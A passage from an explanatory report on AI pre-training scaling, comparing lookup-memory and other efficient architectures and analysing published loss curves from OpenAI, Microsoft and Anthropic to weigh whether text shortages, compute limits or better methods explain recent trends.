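DeepSeek's version is called Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) trained all its models on 262 billion tokens. One Engram model had 27 billion parameters, the same as the MoE model it was derived from. Another had 39.5 billion parameters, 18.5 billion of them in a larger memory table, but used the same amount of computation.

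The smaller Engram model needed 46,000 training steps to reach the loss that the ordinary MoE model reached after 50,000. If every step used the same amount of text, this saved 8 percent of the tokens, or about 21 billion, and a similar share of the compute. At equal loss, the Engram model still did better on tests with long documents.

An 8 percent saving would cover only a small part of one year's growth in demand for text, and the comparison does not show how a lookup memory responds to repetition. Since overfitting in MoE models depends on how many parameters they store, a large table might also memorize repeated passages too closely. But a table that handles common phrases could leave the rest of the network free to learn more general patterns. Telling which effect is stronger would require a test with a fixed amount of unique text.

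### Savings and costs compared

| Design | What it saves | What it costs | Largest tests | Does it lower the need for unique text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Compute per token | Memory and communication between chips | 250 billion total parameters on fresh text; 8.5 billion on repeated text | Lower loss than dense models for up to about 16 passes, but more overfitting beyond that; compute-optimal training uses more text |
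| Looping | Memory for parameters; compute when text repeats | More compute per token for each stored parameter | About 3 billion parameters on trillions of tokens; 1.4 billion on 100 million repeated tokens | Possibly; it lowers loss on repeated text, but the saving in tokens is unmeasured |
| Parallel scaling | Memory for parameters | Compute per token, roughly in proportion to the number of copies | Law fitted to pre-training runs | Not shown |
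| Lookup memory | Compute per token | Memory for the table | 39.5 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens | By about 8 percent in one comparison |

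## What developers' own loss figures show about scaling at the frontier

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that pre-training as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and that the field had reached "peak data." He named agents, synthetic data and computation at answer time as likely successors. Outsiders could not check the claim directly because the leading developers kept their models' losses secret. In November and December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published some of those losses.

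### Reports of a stall

Journalists were already reporting that large training runs had disappointed their developers. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected the evidence in December 2024. OpenAI's Orion model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model had reportedly fallen short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had stopped saying when it would release Claude 3.5 Opus.

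OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many observers found it underwhelming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

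Sutskever attributed these events to a shortage of text, but a shortage of chips would also explain them. On the old trend, training GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations. By You's estimate, this would have required at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000. The run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Training a model 100 times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic.

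Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve their products. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that its performance had scaled as expected. Anthropic used the model to generate synthetic data and judge answers while training the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of selling it. If a company can transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller, cheaper one, it has little reason to sell the large one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

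The three explanations imply different loss curves. If text was the obstacle, loss should have stayed flat until developers found more text or a substitute. If chips were the obstacle, loss should have fallen once new data centers opened. If developers were using their compute for something more profitable, models should have become more capable while their pre-training loss hardly changed.

### OpenAI's curve

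OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. The company measures each base model's loss on held-out code from its internal codebase, before reinforcement learning. Some of the exact values below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives the correct token, assuming the losses are in nats.

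| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, excluding the unreleased model. In this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

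By this measure, OpenAI's pre-training did stall. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, so a failure to predict text better does not explain its users' disappointment. The improvement was only 0.028, about a fifth of the later fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's methods can also improve while its loss curve stays flat, as when it reaches the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model.

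The later fall in loss is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "peak data." The supply of human-written text did not jump in 2026, yet the loss dropped further in nine months than in the previous three years. The available data therefore allowed a lower loss than the limit OpenAI had met in 2024.

### A small test on one company's code

Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and points out that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Because every model is tested on the same data, chance variation in that data affects comparisons between models less than it would if each were tested on different data. A bigger problem is that a small sample of one company's code may not represent code in general, let alone other writing.

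Such a test could favor newer models in several ways. Training data that ends in 2023 contains no code that uses a programming library released in 2025, so a model trained on it will predict such code poorly. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well. Newer training sets could also include code closely related to the test files. All of this could happen without an error by OpenAI, and some of it would still count as learning, but it would exaggerate the improvement on unfamiliar text.

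Pachocki also warns that the oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, trained on so little code that their loss on it would be a poor guide to their general ability. OpenAI still chose this test because it is the one the company relies on most to track its pre-training.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said that OpenAI had given Microsoft permission to report MAI-2's score on the same test. Its loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol and well below the level where OpenAI had been stuck. This result from another company's model makes it less likely that the fall comes only from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data. But MAI-2 is also a recent model and would share any advantage from newer data, and Microsoft has unusual access to OpenAI's materials.

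OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from cl100k to o200k, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. Suppose a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as before will then have about 5 percent higher loss per token, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. An uncorrected change could therefore make GPT-4o look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was, and part of the apparent stall might not be real. The switch to o200k would not explain the 2026 fall unless the tokenizer changed again.

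MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two companies' loss figures are directly comparable. For other companies, Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes and so doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

### The unknown floor

OpenAI does not know the lowest loss any model could achieve on this code. That minimum is above zero, as it is for any text, and its value greatly affects how large the improvement looks.

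With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss above the floor halves for each 50-fold increase in compute, provided the training text grows too. The table applies that rate to the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate comes from small models trained on web text, so the table only illustrates how much the results depend on the floor.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4o's loss above the floor | GPT-6.2 Astra's loss above the floor | Equivalent increase in compute |
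|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.461 | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 12 times |
| 0.65 | 0.254 | 0.111 | About 100 times |

GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two and a half years after GPT-4o. By Nesov's account, the largest training systems became about 3.55 times faster each year, or roughly 24 times faster over that period. If OpenAI's training runs grew at the same pace, larger runs could explain the entire fall in loss without any better methods, but only if the floor is below about 0.57. The published figures are compatible with a floor above or below that value.

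Pachocki predicts that loss will fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but that each small reduction will bring a larger gain in intelligence. A slowdown in this curve would therefore not necessarily mean that capabilities were improving more slowly. Pachocki expects models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so OpenAI evidently believes the floor is lower than that.

### Anthropic's curve

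On December 4, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing its own models' losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper.

The table gives the values 机器之心 lists from Kaplan's charts. The last column is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

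| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
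| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different test data and with different tokenizers, so their figures are useful only for comparing models from the same company. Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its models predict text better.

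Over the whole period, the two companies' losses fell by similar proportions, 26 percent from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's unreleased model and 28 percent from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest. But Anthropic's loss dropped by a tenth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's was flat for all but the last few months of that period. If a shortage of text had stopped progress in 2025, it should have affected both companies, since they train on much the same web text.

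Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a lower loss than Claude 3 Opus, the larger and more expensive model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. Better data or methods must therefore have more than made up for its smaller size.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from then until the unreleased November model. 机器之心 describes the curve as turning much steeper in 2026, but the rate only roughly doubled, far less than the sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI. Even that doubling is overstated, because the later period runs from Mythos Preview's release to the date the November model existed inside the company.

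### Loss and capability

Pachocki argues that loss has tracked the arrival of new abilities surprisingly well. At a loss of 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation, and at 0.91 they could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz objects that many other things improved over the same years, so the correlation does not show that lower loss caused the jump in mathematics.

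Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The three Claude Sonnet models show the difference. Their index rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at 0.279. OpenAI's models show the same pattern on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
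|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, so comparing them roughly isolates the effect of lower loss. A reduction of 0.028 came with a gain of ten points. Training GPT-4o's successors to reason added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3, with almost no change in loss. As the account of cheaper gains suggests, a developer choosing where to spend compute in 2025 had good reason to prefer reinforcement learning. This also helps explain the reception of GPT-4.5, which was a better base model but arrived after o1, which already scored higher.

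The same exchange rate does not hold later. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the index rose by 27.4 points. Even if pre-training deserves all the credit, that is about 5.4 points for each 0.028, roughly half as much as before. (Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public versions and its own in their best internal setup, so comparisons between the companies are less reliable than those within one.)

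Loss and capability also improved at different rates. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its public index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90 percent. OpenAI's loss was almost flat during that acceleration. When the loss then began to fall seven times faster, capability did not speed up to match. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's index score rose by about 17 points a year, only a little faster than the earlier industry trend. METR also found no comparable acceleration in capability, according to 机器之心.

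Pre-training loss is still relevant to capability. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with lower loss after pre-training reached higher scores after reinforcement learning. The leading models of 2026 have much lower loss than their predecessors and also received much more reinforcement learning. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed, because nobody has released results for GPT-6.2 Astra's base model with o3's reinforcement learning, or for o3's base model with Astra's.

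Loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with a model's usefulness. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training, additional training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. Each can raise the measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. Small differences between models, such as the 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, therefore deserve little attention.

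### Compute, data or better methods

OpenAI describes its progress only in general terms. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He attributes a smaller part to AI systems automating the research, although those systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, offers a more specific version. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It then fixed the problem with a model known as Spud in about March 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as bringing together two years of research. The company could apply all of those improvements at once and also had far more computing power than its earlier training runs had used. On this reading, the sharp bend in the curve is two years of delayed progress arriving within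 a few months, and the same pace should not continue indefinitely. gw presents this as the explanation to beat rather than an established fact, and it fits Anthropic's steadier curve.

Anthropic's disclosures about compute are more surprising. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, often much less. Nesov's calculation for a leading run that year was 40 times 10^26. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish credits improved algorithms for much of the recent gain in capability. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

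A run of that size does not need an extraordinary amount of text. This table uses the same formula as the earlier projections of token demand:

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 20 (the Chinchilla rule) | 18 trillion |
| 240 (Nesov's ratio for very sparse models) | 63 trillion |
| 670 (the larger DeepSeek-V4) | 106 trillion |

DeepSeek has disclosed a training run on 45 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates the effective stock of text at 300 trillion. Unless Anthropic overtrains its models even more heavily than DeepSeek does, most of its 2026 models could have trained on existing text with little repetition, though good text on particular subjects may still have been scarce. Anthropic's results are evidence that better methods can postpone the point at which text runs out, by getting more from a run of a given size. They don't show that developers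 can keep lowering loss after that point, because these models probably never reached it.

"Algorithms" is a broad term in these statements. In Patel and Han's experiments, better datasets saved more compute than better training recipes did, and a developer could describe either as algorithmic progress. The figure of 10^26 operations covers only the final training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it. A company could therefore use a lot of compute to produce better training text and still report a modest final run.

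Synthetic data is a particularly plausible cause of OpenAI's improvement on code, because developers can generate programs and test them automatically. In the largest experiment by Roberts and colleagues, synthetic text lowered the loss on code but not on ordinary web text. OpenAI's curve might look flatter on novels or news, but the company has not published such a test for these models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test scores, training data and interviews. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes the assessment's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out growth in compute as the cause. New data, hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain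 why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. This estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The acceleration also concerns capability rather than loss, and its timing has a simpler explanation. The long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) observes that OpenAI's score on the capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's score did the same in late 2025, perhaps simply because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the acceleration is little evidence about pre-training or the supply of text.

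### The view that scaling is reaching its limits

OpenAI's pre-training loss fell faster in 2026 than at any earlier point on its published curve, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models with lower losses than any they sell. The November 2026 report of AI100, Stanford University's long-term study of artificial intelligence, takes the contrary view that scaling is reaching limits. That view is difficult to defend for pre-training loss at the leading companies.

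The view is easier to defend if "scaling" means enlarging the model, the text and the compute while keeping the method the same. OpenAI's curve was flat for most of three years, and the company credits research as well as compute for the recovery. Anthropic says that algorithms drove its recent gains more than larger runs did. A developer that had only added compute and text to its 2023 method might well have found the returns disappointing, but no company has published results from such a run.
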